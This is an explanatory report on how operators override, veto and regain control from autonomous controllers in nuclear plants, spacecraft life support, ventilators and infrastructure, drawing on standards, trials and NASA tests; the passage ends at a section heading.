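Standards are recorded expert judgement. A committee agrees on a rule after years of operating experience and argument, usually without experimental evidence. People who build and run plants under a rule have strong reasons to look for its flaws, so a rule that survives deserves some weight. But agreement can't show how many accidents the rule prevents, and rules become outdated. NRC's *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025) proposed adding the 2018 edition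 of IEEE 603, the main American standard for nuclear safety systems, to federal rules. At the time, those rules pointed new applicants to the 1991 edition, which does not directly discuss digital computers. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the NRC proposed a much wider overhaul of reactor licensing in July 2026.

IEEE 603 also applies only to safety systems, such as the one that shuts the reactor down. An autonomous controller that regulates the plant would normally fall outside it, but NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Conformance to IEEE Std. 603* (2007) lets reviewers use the standard as a starting point for other systems that are highly important to safety.

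### Four kinds of override

| Override | Example | What the operator takes on |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping the machine | Switching off a planner that keeps cycling the cabin fans | Everything the planner was doing, unless a fallback does it |
| Vetoing one action | Refusing a plan to turn off an absorbent bed | The consequences of that refusal |
| Replacing it with manual control | Moving the feedwater valve by hand | Continuous control of the valve |
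| Disabling a protection | Bypassing a faulty level detector | The risk that a real fault gets no response |

Disabling a protection is the easiest override to forget, because the plant runs as before. An operator can also start an action the machine has not taken, such as shutting down the reactor. Nuclear rules give operators much more freedom to start a protective action than to stop one, because a needless shutdown mostly costs money.

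### Whose command wins

Suppose the level controller is signaling the feedwater valve to open to 55%, but an operator has switched to manual and set it to 40%. Two level detectors then read above 69%, so the protection system commands the valve to close. Priority logic determines which command reaches the valve. Typically, protection commands take priority over the operator's, which take priority over the controller's, so the valve closes.

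*Apparatus and method for prioritization of multiple commands*, a patent, describes two ways to settle conflicts between commands. In one, a safety-grade system takes priority over an ordinary one. In the other, two systems have equal rank, and the equipment goes to a safe state if they disagree. Equal rank works only if the designer can name a state that is always safe. A cabin's oxygen valve has no such state, because the crew needs it closed in a fire and open when oxygen is running low.

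Building engineers rank commands by purpose as well as by source. *Command Priorities and Priority Arrays*, a help page for building-management software, lists 16 levels with "manual life safety" at the top. BACnet, a widely used building-control standard, also has 16 levels, with automatic life safety second and ordinary manual commands eighth. This ranking lets someone fighting a fire override the automatic smoke controls without letting someone do so because a room is stuffy.

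Giving manual commands a high rank is no use if they have to pass through a computer that has failed. NRC's *Manual Initiation of Protective Actions* (2008), a draft guide that the agency finalised in 2010, therefore places manual controls downstream of the digital safety system's outputs, where a software fault cannot block them. Ideally, the manual and automatic paths share only the final switching devices and the equipment they operate. IEEE 603 requires that operators be able to start every automatic protective action by hand from the control room, with as few separate movements as possible. Under the draft, that manual command should do everything the automatic signal would, including starting the supporting systems.

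The standard also limits manual control. According to wording quoted by the NRC, manual control must not stop the safety system from working after a single failure or take away the operator's means of starting protective actions.

### Why protective actions run to completion

IEEE 603 requires a protective sequence to continue until it is complete, whether a person or a machine started it. Engineers achieve this with a "seal-in", a circuit that holds the command after the signal that caused it has gone.

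The steam generator shows why protective actions need a seal-in. Auxiliary pumps start when the water level falls to 11.5%. If a steam relief valve then opens, swell can briefly lift the reading above that limit while the generator is still losing water. Without a seal-in, the pumps could stop and start as the reading moved above and below the limit. Stopping halfway can also be worse than finishing or never starting. If the valves have cut off main feedwater but the auxiliary pumps have not started, the generator gets no water.

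Under the draft guide, interlocks that protect equipment may interrupt the sequence, and so may an operator when a procedure directs it, for example after verifying that the action was spurious. The NRC also accepts a seal-in that is delayed until the system confirms a valid command, provided the system still responds in time.

The completion rule predates the Three Mile Island accident. It appears in the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Manual Initiation of Protective Actions*, the 1973 guide that the 2008 draft was meant to replace. The rule suits control rods, which are either in the reactor or not. It is much harder to say when emergency cooling is complete, because a damaged plant may need water for days and somebody has to adjust the flow. A seal-in can make sure the pumps start, but it can't determine when it is safe to throttle them. Letting operators intervene "when directed by procedure"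 also depends on the procedure being sound, and the Three Mile Island crew had learned to fear a full pressurizer.

Some protective actions have no automatic version. The NRC draft lets designers leave an action to operators if they consider the time available, the plant conditions and the displays. The time is "normally 30 minutes unless specifically justified", which looks like a convention that includes a margin. Under a 1983 NRC contract, Oak Ridge National Laboratory carried out simulator studies and task analyses to develop criteria for safety-related operator actions. Analysts estimated the equipment and installation cost of automating the manual controls in question at $53.7 million. A 2019 industry standard described by GlobalSpec covers methods for calculating and validating the times operators need, and times validated on a plant's own crews are better evidence than a round number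 such as 30 minutes.

### Spacecraft, patients and European infrastructure

NASA's human-rating standard sets technical requirements for spacecraft that carry people. Under this standard, the crew must be able to override "higher level software control and automation", including an automated abort, when switching to manual control will not cause a catastrophic event.

The exception is narrow because it concerns the *transition* to manual control. The designer need not offer an override if the spacecraft would break up as soon as the automation disengaged, but the exception does not obviously apply if the crew could take over smoothly and then make a fatal mistake ten minutes later. Designers also have to decide in advance whether to offer the override, even though the same switch might be harmless in orbit and deadly during launch. They could make it available only in certain phases of flight,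 but the software would then need to identify the current phase.

Two other NASA requirements affect the design of the override. The spacecraft must tolerate at least one inadvertent operator action without a catastrophe, and NASA counts people in control centres as operators. Functions whose loss would be catastrophic must also be able to run without help from Earth, so a cabin's air supply cannot depend on a ground controller's approval.

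Medical rule-makers have concentrated on what happens after automatic control fails. A physiologic closed-loop controller measures a patient's condition and adjusts the treatment itself, as when a ventilator changes the oxygen it delivers to keep blood oxygen on target. The international standard for developing these controllers, IEC 60601-1-10, and the US Food and Drug Administration's non-binding 2023 guidance both cover a fallback mode, which the device enters when it can no longer control the treatment properly.

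Choosing a ventilator's fallback is a clinical decision as much as an engineering one. If the oxygen sensor slips off a patient's finger, the ventilator could hold its last oxygen setting or move to a preset one, and sound an alarm either way. The last setting may be too low for a patient who is getting worse. A high preset would protect that patient but could damage a premature baby's eyes. Switching off would be worse than either for someone who cannot breathe unaided.

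The EU AI Act covers many industries, so its requirements are more general. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) explain in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* that the Act treats AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in managing road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. The Act does not ban fully automatic operation of such systems. Article 14 requires that, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a high-risk system can disregard or reverse its output and use a stop button or similar procedure to halt the system in a safe state. They must also be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much.

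The 2024 text applied these duties to critical infrastructure from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest, so an operator of such a system should check the date in the amended law.

A "halt in a safe state" is easy to provide for software that recommends repairs, but software that balances a grid has one only if other equipment can take over the balancing. Sharma and Pursiainen therefore match oversight to the task. They would let machines act alone on millisecond load balancing, keep a supervisor with an override for steady operation, and require approval before high-consequence steps such as restoring service. In a crisis, people would set the goals and limits. The scheme is sensible, but it comes from literature and policy documents, and nobody has tested it on operators.

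### Who should have the last word

Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, argue that automation must always allow override because people are responsible for the outcome even while the machine is in control. It is unfair to blame someone for an action they could not stop, but this does not show that an override would make the plant safer. Holding the designer responsible could also fix the unfairness.

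Opponents of a universal override point to how operators perform in emergencies. Sharma and Pursiainen note that stress and information overload narrow people's attention and make misjudgements more common. Some faults also develop too fast for anyone to assess.

Both sides are partly arguing about whose information is better at that moment. Let q be the chance that the operator is right when they think the machine is wrong. Let C be the harm from cancelling a correct action, and L the harm from letting a wrong one continue. Overriding does less expected harm when

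q > C / (C + L)

If wrongly overriding the machine would do as much harm as wrongly deferring to it, the operator should override whenever they are more likely than the machine to be right. If the harms are unequal, the operator needs much more or much less confidence before overriding.

Suppose, using invented figures, that cancelling a needed emergency injection of cooling water does 20 times as much harm as letting a spurious one run. Cancelling is then justified only if the operator is at least 95% likely to be right. If 50 of every 1,000 injections are spurious and operators judge 90% of both kinds correctly, they will identify 45 of the spurious injections but also mistake 95 of the 950 needed ones for spurious. An operator who wants to cancel will therefore be right in only 45 of 140 cases, or 32%.

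This is a good reason to require verification. If a second, independent check correctly identifies 90% of the spurious injections that reach it and mistakes 1% of the real ones for spurious, the figure rises to about 98%, which passes. The check has to be independent, though, and the pressurizer level at Three Mile Island was not.

If the harms are reversed, so that leaving a faulty controller running is 20 times worse than stopping a sound one, the threshold for overriding drops to about 5%. The same operator, still right only 32% of the time, should then override immediately. An operator can therefore merit final authority over one machine but not another in the same control room.

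Jalaeian and colleagues' main example is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose automation kept pushing the nose down while the pilots fought it. Two aircraft crashed and 346 people died. The case strongly supports giving pilots a way to stop a faulty controller, though the aircraft already had one, a pair of switches that cut power to the trim motor. The day before the first crash, another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft, used the switches and landed safely. The next day's crew did not use them. In the second crash, the pilots used the switches but then could not turn the manual trim wheel against the force of the air. So crews also had to recognise that they should use the switches, and the manual control had to work at the speed they were flying.

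The rules differ in how well they handle the two kinds of mistake.

| Rules | Correct action cancelled in error | Faulty controller that will not stop |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safety systems | Seal-in and verification make this harder, but a bad procedure can still direct it | Separate manual controls start protective actions despite failed software |
| NASA human rating | Barred only where the transition itself would be catastrophic | The crew can override higher-level automation |
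| Medical closed-loop control | A sound fallback may limit the harm | Fallback helps if the device detects its own fault; otherwise a clinician must act |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Awareness of over-reliance does little here, since the operator is relying on the machine too *little* | People can interrupt the system, if it has a safe state |

A designer can also raise q by adding a second independent reading, and lower C by providing a good fallback, so that stopping the controller no longer leaves the plant uncontrolled. With a fallback, the designer can let operators stop a regulating controller whenever they like with little downside, while still requiring verification to cancel protective actions.

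Jalaeian and colleagues drew on 120 articles and had 21 practitioners try successive versions of their 14 design rules, most of which concern displays. The practitioners judged the rules' wording and how well existing designs followed them. The researchers did not compare accident or error rates with and without an override, and they call for empirical evaluation.

### Confirming an override

Under NASA's tolerance requirement, a designer cannot let one accidental press cause a catastrophe. Designers commonly make the operator arm a control before activating it. NASA also asks developers of hazardous commands to consider all the conditions that must hold before each command can run safely. It warns that longer command paths raise the chance of a wrong response.

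Requiring two steps for an override protects against slips but not against mistaken beliefs. The crew at Three Mile Island meant to cut the injection and would presumably have pressed "confirm" as well. To help catch mistaken beliefs, a screen could show the readings that should look different if the automatic action were spurious. This may not be enough either, because many of the Berlin students opened the right readings and still accepted a false diagnosis. NASA asks for a human error analysis to verify the tolerance requirement, which is a weaker test than watching crews make the choice.

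Confirmation also takes time. It makes sense before someone cancels emergency cooling, and very little sense on the switch that stops a runaway motor.

### How long an override lasts

On the 737 MAX, pilots could interrupt the automation with a thumb switch, but it restarted five seconds after they let go, so in effect their override kept expiring. A crew member repairing a fan would similarly want an override with no time limit, so that the fan doesn't restart during the repair. But a limit would help if the crew member finished the repair and forgot to turn the fan back on.

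The nuclear rules tie some overrides to plant conditions instead of a time limit. An operating bypass switches off a protection that is unnecessary in the current conditions, for example during start-up. When conditions change and the protection becomes necessary, the system must remove the bypass automatically, and the NRC gives the operator no role in the removal. People control a maintenance bypass because the equipment may be in pieces, and the control room operator must give permission for access.

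A time limit on a veto can also make people feel rushed, as it sometimes did in the regulator's experiments. It is one of the few interface choices here that have been tested directly in experiments, mostly on students.

### Showing what is disabled

After Three Mile Island, the US regulator added a requirement for automatic indication of whether safety systems are bypassed or operable. The NRC (1997) lists this requirement among the action items that followed the accident. Operators should therefore not have to rely on a logbook or a colleague's memory to know a system's status.

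A light marked "bypassed" still leaves out what the bypass has done to the protection. Suppose any two of four detectors can shut down the reactor, and one detector fails. Under the NRC guidance, the computer counts the failed detector as a vote for shutdown, unless an operator has already bypassed it. If each of the other three independently misses 1% of real faults and gives a false signal in 1% of healthy periods, the choice looks like this:

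| Failed detector | Votes still needed | Real faults missed | False shutdowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as a vote | 1 of 3 | 1 in a million | 3% |
| Bypassed | 2 of 3 | 0.03% | 0.03% |

With the bypass on, the system avoids about 99% of false shutdowns but misses roughly 300 times as many real faults. Operators will notice false shutdowns but may never see a missed fault, so they have a steady incentive to use the bypass. Displaying how many votes are still needed for a shutdown would at least show them the tradeoff.

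### Giving control back

Priority logic can make it hard to restore the automation. In the feedwater example, when the protection system releases the valve, the valve goes to the operator's forgotten 40% setting because that command still outranks the controller's. Building-management software handles this by letting users release commands as well as issue them, and by displaying the commands that remain at each priority level. A control room could display a similar list, with the time of each command and the name of the person who gave it.

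Automation should not always resume by itself. When a nuclear safety computer restarts after losing power, the NRC wants pumps and valves to stay in their predefined failure state unless a valid safety signal moves them. The operator makes any other change, following a procedure. Before handing the plant back to the controller, the operator would benefit from seeing its first planned action in time to refuse it.

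## Life-support controllers in test habitats and hospitals

Committees wrote the override rules for spacecraft and ventilators. Engineers and clinicians have also run autonomous life-support controllers for months at a time, mainly in test chambers at NASA's Johnson Space Center and in intensive care units.

### Recycling water for sixteen months

In 1995, a man spent 15 days sharing air with a chamber of wheat, which absorbed his carbon dioxide and gave him oxygen. Control software monitored the crop's climate and nutrients and raised warnings. Two years later, two men and two women lived in a larger chamber for 91 days while a second version of the software moved oxygen and carbon dioxide between the crew, a wheat crop and storage tanks. *Intelligent Control of A Water Recovery System* (Bonasso, Kortenkamp and Thronesbery, 2003) describes these tests and a longer one that ran from January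 2001 to April 2002.

In the long test, the system turned volunteers' urine and wash water into drinking-quality water. Bacteria removed organic matter and ammonia, and a reverse osmosis unit pushed the water through membranes to remove salts. An evaporator recovered more water from the leftover brine, and a final stage removed traces of contamination. The software had to handle about 200 sensors and actuators day and night.

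The software, called 3T, has three layers. The bottom layer turns valves, sets pump speeds and reads sensors, and the middle layer combines these actions into sequences. To purge brine from the reverse osmosis unit, for example, the middle layer starts the feed pump, stops the recirculation pump, relieves the pressure downstream and then switches the valves. If one sequence fails, the middle layer tries another, and as a last resort it puts the equipment into a safe state. The top layer plans ahead, but for most of the water test the engineers did the planning themselves.

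3T ran unattended for 6,684 of 6,768 hours, or 98.75%. The 6,768 hours cover only 282 days, about nine of the sixteen months. The percentage also doesn't measure how long each interruption lasted, and the bacteria could not survive more than five or six hours without feed water. The other 84 hours could have been fourteen dangerous six-hour stoppages or about 500 harmless ten-minute ones.

### Taking over one part

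Adjustable autonomy lets people take over part of a system while the rest stays automatic. The layers of 3T made this fairly easy. Staff could command a single pump or valve, order a sequence such as a purge, or switch off the automation of one subsystem. They could also signal to the other subsystems that a connected one was unavailable. If the evaporator was down for maintenance, for instance, the reverse osmosis unit sent its brine to an overflow tank.

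The engineers built these controls to test their own code, then gave them to the test staff, who needed to command the equipment directly during installation and the first three months.

Midway through the test, staff had to start purging by hand the eight long coiled tubes that held some of the bacteria. Purging often lowered the pressure enough to trigger an automatic shutdown, so the engineers added a "Purge By Staff" control to the main display. For twenty minutes after someone selected it, low pressure triggered a warning but no shutdown. The shutdown protection then turned back on automatically.

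This override was narrow, and nobody had to remember to cancel it. However, a real loss of pressure during those twenty minutes would also have produced only a warning. That risk is reasonable while someone is working at the tubes, but less so if they leave early.

Later work kept the option of partial control. Bonasso's *A Distributed 3T Control System to Manage Readiness Testing* describes a year-long test of a wastewater distiller that 3T ran continuously, though people could still intervene in parts or all of it.

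### Tools that nobody had planned

In the earlier chamber tests, staff had watched the plant around the clock in three shifts. Once the water team let 3T run alone, they wanted to see the plant from their offices, find out later what it had done, and know when to come in. The engineers had to add tools for this during the test.

| What happened | What the engineers added |
|---|---|
| Staff no longer sat beside the plant | Displays on office computers, logs on a web page, and a duty engineer who checked every six hours |
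| The control layers lost contact with each other | A timer that put each subsystem into a protected state after five minutes, and an alert on the displays |
| A log with five-minute intervals missed membrane cleanings that took four minutes | A detector that used 15-second data and marked each cleaning in the log |
| Power cuts and about 25 equipment stoppages interrupted operation | A record of the system's state every 30 seconds, so that 3T could resume where it had stopped |
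| Staff came in at night and on weekends to clear the bacteria's tubes | A scheduler that checked the tubes every hour, with pressure limits that staff could adjust |

The five-minute timer was added after two expensive failures. Every six weeks or so, a faulty data packet stopped the middle layer. About an hour later the message server crashed, which also stopped the bottom layer, but the pumps kept running at their last settings. In one case a pump emptied a tank and pushed air into the final treatment stage. In another, the reverse osmosis unit drew in air at high pressure, which ruined its membranes. These stoppages happened after the last check at about 11 p.m., when nobody was there to notice. As with the stalled alarm program in Ohio, people needed to know that the software had stopped, but here the equipment also needed automatic protection.

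Even with the new displays, the duty engineer could only watch from home because, for security reasons, the team did not allow commands from outside the laboratory, although restarting a subsystem remotely would have been convenient several times.

The staff's trust in 3T depended heavily on what they had seen it do. During preparations in 2000, a failing power supply repeatedly reset the control computers and stopped the feed pumps, and the staff arrived one morning to find the bacteria dead. After more resets, the water team switched to manual control. They waited two weeks after the engineers replaced the power supply before using 3T again, and kept people on watch until 3T caught a failed pump. Their caution seems sensible, because the fault was intermittent and a few days without a reset were weak evidence that it had been fixed.

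Bonasso and colleagues reported on their own system and had no manually controlled plant to compare it with. Their account is more believable because it includes the ruined membranes and dead bacteria. It gives good evidence that unattended operation created new interaction work, but it does not record how many hours that work took.

### A diagnostic assistant for the crew

*Virtual Assistant for Anomaly Resolution in Long Duration Exploration Missions* (Selva, Josan and colleagues, 2022) describes Daphne-AT, a virtual assistant that helps astronauts find and fix life-support faults. It receives live readings from a simulated habitat and uses a network of several hundred facts and links about components, faults and repair procedures. Crew members can click through its suggestions or ask it questions in ordinary language, but they carry out the repair themselves.

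Josan, Dutta and Abbott (2024) tested the Daphne-AT assistant in a laboratory with 12 participants. Each participant handled five faults with the assistant and five without it. With the assistant, they resolved more faults in less time and reported a lower workload.

Their overall self-rated awareness (SART) did not change significantly, although they reported better understanding and lower demands on their attention. Both changes should raise a SART score, so participants may also have had less attention to give, or the sample may have been too small to show the overall gain.

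The researchers then tested Daphne-AT in HERA, a NASA habitat in Houston where crews of four live for 45 days on a simulated mission. In the first phase, each crew member worked alone on six faults, three with the assistant and three without. In the second, the whole crew worked together on six harder faults, again using the assistant for half of them. Texas A&M Engineering reports that the assistant made no significant difference to how quickly crews resolved faults.

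Selva attributes this to HERA crews having more training and experience than the students. They also had more time with the assistant and more chances to practise on different faults. This is plausible, since someone who already knows the procedure gains little from having a machine find it. But three faults per condition is very few, and "no significant effect" does not rule out a useful time saving. The number of people is also unclear. Texas A&M Engineering mentions eight crews, while *Effects of Using a Virtual Assistant on Human Trust in Automation* (Josan, 2024) reports 16 people on four missions.

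Josan also compared trust scores, which averaged 30.7 in the laboratory, 26.0 when HERA crew members worked alone and 30.6 when they worked as a group. Each average has a standard error of about 3, so the apparent drop among the more experienced HERA participants could easily be due to chance.

These experiments compared working with and without an assistant, whereas the AutoCAMS experiments also had the aid give a wrong diagnosis. An astronaut who uses Daphne-AT for months would eventually need to recognise a bad suggestion. *Virtual Assistants for Anomaly Treatment* (Dutta, 2022) discusses combining the assistant's data with information from the crew to improve its diagnoses. That could also give the crew a reason to check the equipment before accepting a diagnosis.

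### When Earth is too far away to supervise

Mission control currently does nearly all the creative problem-solving on crewed missions, according to Parisi (2024). That cannot continue at Mars, where a radio signal can take 22 minutes each way and the Sun blocks communication for nearly two weeks during a solar conjunction. With that delay, even an instant reply to a fault report would reach the crew 44 minutes after the fault. In the earlier feedwater example, the reactor would have shut down 19 minutes before the advice arrived.

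Ground staff can still set goals for the next day and look for slow trends, but only someone on board can supervise a takeover. The need for one would probably not be rare, since Parisi's slides report 68 high-priority incidents, of which 33 were vehicle faults of unknown cause that needed urgent diagnosis.

*Effects of Communication Delay on Human Spaceflight Missions* concludes that even short delays, from seconds to a minute, make it harder for ground controllers to catch problems that develop quickly. A crew on the Moon might assume that ground controllers are watching, when they would see a fast fault too late. Mission planners need to decide beforehand which faults the crew will handle alone.

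A false alarm on the International Space Station shows how much ground controllers now contribute. On 14 January 2015, an alarm warned that toxic ammonia from the cooling system might be entering the cabin. Software stopped the ventilation, and the crew sheltered in the Russian segment. Ground controllers found no other signs of a leak, traced the alarm to a faulty data unit, and cleared it by restarting the unit.

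*Toward Evidence-Driven Human-Agent-Robot Teaming for Earth-Independent Anomaly Triage* (Lopez-Francos, Shalal and Gallagher, 2026) adapts this event to a flight to Mars. In its design, an AI coordinator may gather evidence by questioning the crew or sending a robot into the closed module. Any action that changes the spacecraft needs the crew's permission, except for safety responses approved in advance. Even if the robot finds no ammonia, the module stays closed until a separate measurement confirms that the air is safe.

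That rule makes sense because wrongly reopening the module could kill someone, whereas waiting mostly causes delay. Lopez-Francos and colleagues built a prototype and ran the whole sequence with a small wheeled robot, mock equipment and a simulated ammonia reading. The demonstration shows that the parts can work together, but they have not yet measured whether the system helps a crew make better decisions.

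Crews on a real spacecraft can take over work from the ground. *Demonstrating Autonomous Mission Operations Onboard the International Space Station*, by Frank, Iverson and colleagues, describes an experiment in which station crews managed a water quality analyser and a set of support laptops themselves. The laptops were not critical, so the experiment tested the change of responsibility at much lower risk than handing over the air supply.

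*The Impact of Delayed Communication on NASA's Human-Systems Operations*, a systematic review, found few studies of problem-solving under the longest Mars communication delays, and few of delays like those at the Moon. Simulated missions also tend to change several things at once. In Mars 500, a long isolation study, crews liked having more autonomy, but Karasinski (2025) notes that the autonomy came with a communication delay, so the two effects can't be separated.

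A study in the AMADEE-24 Mars simulation used a better design for this purpose. In *Staying Alive*, Bhatia, Schirm and colleagues (2024) had participants maintain a simulated life-support bioreactor with no help, with an AI chatbot, with human support after a ten-minute delay, or with both. Varying the two kinds of help separately lets researchers see whether the chatbot can replace a distant expert or only helps alongside one.

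### Telling a distant machine what to do

A supervisor on Earth also has to give the machine goals it can pursue without further clarification. In *Human-Computer Interaction Glow Up*, Chan, Argueta and colleagues (2021) interviewed ten people who had worked on the Curiosity and Perseverance rovers. They studied how these people exchanged information with each other to learn what a more autonomous spacecraft would need from them.

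Scientists on the rover teams started the day with only a rough idea of their goals. Engineers told them what power and time would allow, and together they negotiated a precise plan over several rounds. Some staff specialised in translating between the two groups. The missions created these coordinating roles only after months of operations, much as the water team discovered its display needs during the test.

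Chan and colleagues argue that planning software should help people develop a goal by comparing possible outcomes, rather than assume, as much of it does, that someone can state the whole goal at the start. In a cabin, for example, the crew might first ask for lower carbon dioxide, then see that the plan would delay a water purge and settle for a smaller reduction. The interviews support this as a description of rover planning, but they cannot show that it would work for life support, where there are fewer scientific choices and some limits are not negotiable.

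### How a closed-loop ventilator works

Hospitals have tested autonomous life support on far more people than NASA has. The best-studied recent example is INTELLiVENT-ASV, a ventilator mode that adjusts the patient's breathing and oxygen supply.

One loop controls carbon dioxide. The ventilator measures it in the air the patient breathes out and changes the total volume of air per minute to keep it within a target range. It then has to choose between a few deep breaths and many shallow ones. Some of each breath fills only the airways, where no gas exchange takes place, so the useful flow is

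useful air per minute = breaths per minute × (volume of a breath − airway volume)

If a patient needs 4.5 litres of useful air a minute and the airways hold 150 ml, the ventilator could give 10 breaths of 600 ml, 15 of 450 ml or 30 of 300 ml. Larger breaths stretch the lungs more, but half of each 300 ml breath is wasted in the airways. INTELLiVENT-ASV uses formulas to estimate which combination requires the least work and mechanical power.

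The other loop measures oxygen in the blood with a sensor on the skin. If the reading falls below its target, the ventilator can supply more oxygen or raise the pressure that keeps the lungs partly open between breaths.

Clinicians choose the targets to suit the patient. The Bottom Line's *ACTiVE*, a review of the largest trial, lists the starting targets, all of which clinicians could override at any time.

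| Patient | Carbon dioxide target (mmHg) | Blood oxygen target | Pressure between breaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal lungs | 35–45 | 92–96% | Typically 5 cmH₂O |
| Severe lung injury (ARDS) | Not specified | 88–94% | Automatic, usually 8–16 cmH₂O |
| Long-term high carbon dioxide | 45–55 | Not specified | Manual |
| Brain injury | About 35 | 95–99% | Manual |

In the last two rows, clinicians set one pressure by hand and the ventilator controls the rest, which is an example of adjustable autonomy. The ventilator can also reduce its support as the patient starts to breathe unaided. If breathing becomes too weak or blood oxygen drops, it restores the previous level without waiting for a nurse.

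### What the largest trial measured

The ACTiVE trial compared INTELLiVENT-ASV with conventional ventilation at seven intensive care units in the Netherlands and Switzerland. *Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days* (2026) reports results for 1,201 of the 1,514 randomised patients. The researchers excluded most of the others for lack of written consent. The main outcome was the number of days in the first 28 that a patient was alive and off the ventilator.

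| Outcome | Closed loop | Conventional |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 602 | 599 |
| Median days alive and off the ventilator | 16.7 | 16.3 |
| Died within 28 days | 37.2% | 36.5% |
| Severe lack of oxygen | 16.0% | 21.1% |
| Needed rescue treatment | 14.4% | 20.3% |

The difference in the main outcome was not significant (p = 0.23). The last two rows favour the closed loop, but those differences were no longer significant after the researchers corrected for testing multiple outcomes. Ventilation quality was better with the closed loop, though The Bottom Line notes that only 13% of patients had enough data.

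Clinicians interested enough in ventilation to join a trial treated the conventional group carefully under a strict protocol, so matching their results is respectable. In a hospital with fewer specialists, the closed loop might compare more favorably with conventional care, or staff might be less able to notice when it went wrong.

The published outcomes cover patients and their ventilation, but not how often clinicians adjusted the settings, how well they understood what the ventilator was doing, or how they managed when they took over. The Bottom Line suggests that the closed loop could reduce the work of doctors and nurses, but leaves the effect on workload to further research. It also summarises an earlier systematic review by Goossen and colleagues, which found closed-loop systems at least as good as professionals at choosing correct settings, though the studies were too small to establish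 the systems' efficacy. This finding also concerns control decisions rather than supervision.

The closest thing to a measure of overrides is the share of ventilated hours spent in the assigned mode, which was 96% for the median closed-loop patient. For someone ventilated for 3.3 days, the median among survivors in that group, the other 4% would be about three hours. Those hours might include a clinician rescuing a patient from a bad setting or a routine change of equipment, and the two can't be told apart from the percentage.

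Rare interaction failures can also be too small to detect in average patient outcomes. ACTiVE was large enough to detect a difference of about 1.5 ventilator-free days, but if one patient in 200 lost 20 ventilator-free days because of a bungled takeover, the average would fall by only 0.1 days.

### Astronauts and patients

Astronauts are never far from the cabin, but they breathe the air they supervise, so a fault can weaken their judgement, as happened to the pilots on the Helios flight. An intensive care patient is often sedated and cannot intervene. The nurse who responds can still think clearly, but may be looking after someone else when the alarm sounds.

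The time available to respond to a failure also differs between habitats and hospitals. HERA has a volume of 148.6 cubic metres (Bell, 2023). If four people sealed in a cabin of that size each produced 1 kg of carbon dioxide a day, the concentration would rise by about 0.06 percentage points an hour and take roughly eleven hours to go from 0.3% to 1%. A patient who cannot breathe unaided may be in danger within minutes of losing support.

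A cabin designer can therefore often give the crew time to compare sensors and test an explanation, and should work on displays that help them do so. A ventilator needs an immediate automatic fallback and an alarm that brings someone to the bedside, where staff can then diagnose the fault. But a cabin crew could also have only minutes to respond to a toxic leak, a fire or a hole in the hull.

### The value of long use

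Bonasso and colleagues saw problems that take months to appear, so a short laboratory experiment would miss them. Devices gradually took longer to start, which made the software report failures. The team replaced almost every control computer and needed about six months to learn to tell software faults from worn equipment reliably. They expected future crews to find this harder, because people who seldom look at a plant do not learn its normal readings.

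Even long use produces few tests of a dangerous takeover. If none of the 602 closed-loop patients had been harmed by one, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 1 in 200 (95% confidence). Staff also fix problems as they find them, as the water team did with its timers, so the system may be much safer at the end of a test than at the start.

Developers' reports also need some caution. In 2022, Selva and colleagues wrote that all results so far showed significant improvements in performance, workload and awareness with Daphne-AT. The developers later published more mixed results, but a hospital or space agency that had relied on the first announcement would have expected too much.

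Researchers could learn more from the next trial by recording every mode change, who made it, and why. Ventilators already log some changes automatically, but the logs cannot capture the reasons for them. Researchers could learn these by briefly asking the nurse after each takeover what the machine had been doing and what seemed wrong.

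## How much work on autonomous power control deals with operators

The largest ventilator trial recorded a lot about patients but very little about the clinicians supervising the machines. Research on autonomous reactor control may be similarly unbalanced. A review of some of its papers and reports could check this by noting whether each one defines the operator's role, specifies an interface, and tests the result with people.

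### Oak Ridge's plans

Oak Ridge National Laboratory's 2003 survey, *Autonomous Control of Nuclear Power Plants*, reviewed attempts to combine conventional controllers with neural networks, expert systems and similar methods. Researchers had tried these combinations for start-up, emergency shutdown, fault diagnosis, alarm processing and following changes in demand. According to the survey, engineers could automate most of a reactor's control and operation, which would improve safety and save money. Its abstract does not discuss what operators would do after this automation.

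Later work at the laboratory deals more with operators. In *Transformational Challenge Reactor Autonomous Control System Framework and Key Enabling Technologies*, Cetiner and Ramuhalli (2019) planned the controls of a small helium-cooled demonstration reactor. They warn that operators who are out of the loop lose their mental picture of the plant, and they want designers to analyse how people and automation will work together. One of their five basic requirements is that the autonomous controller "shall not override operator commands". Staff could also start the reactor and bring it to full power from ordinary panels, with the autonomous controller switched off.

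The framework goes into much less detail on how any of this would work. It has about six pages on sensors embedded in the core and five on mathematical methods of decision-making, but only two paragraphs and a diagram on dividing functions between people and machines. It also spends more than a page on licensing rules, many of which concern staffing. It has no section on the operator's interface or on tests with people. Page counts are a crude measure of effort, but a gap this large probably reflects a real difference in effort.

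*Concepts for Autonomous Operation of Microreactors* (Ramuhalli and Cetiner, 2019) sets out 11 requirements for full autonomy in very small reactors. Three directly concern operators: a description of who does what, the ability to accept commands, and decisions that the system can explain. Ramuhalli and Cetiner call the division of work between people and machines the starting point of the whole engineering process. Yet their list of technologies that still need work covers sensors, fault diagnosis, prediction of wear and decision-making, but leaves out displays and handovers.

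The two reports also differ on the operator's role. Suppose an operator sets the reactor to 60% power while the controller predicts that demand will require 80%. Under the May framework, the power stays at 60%. The September report instead calls for the controller to "appropriately prioritize" the operator's commands along with other control decisions, so the result would depend on priorities that nobody had yet set.

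Rare events are another example. The diagram in the May framework lists accidents, including those beyond what the plant was designed for, among the operator's functions. The September report suggests that economics may lead designers to prepare responses only for the most likely scenarios and leave some unlikely but serious events to the autonomous system. Bainbridge had the opposite worry, that operators would be left with whatever designers could not automate. The two reports cover different reactors, so they do not strictly contradict each other, but a display designer would need to know whether the operator or the autonomous system was responsible for such events.

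### Proving that a start-up can finish

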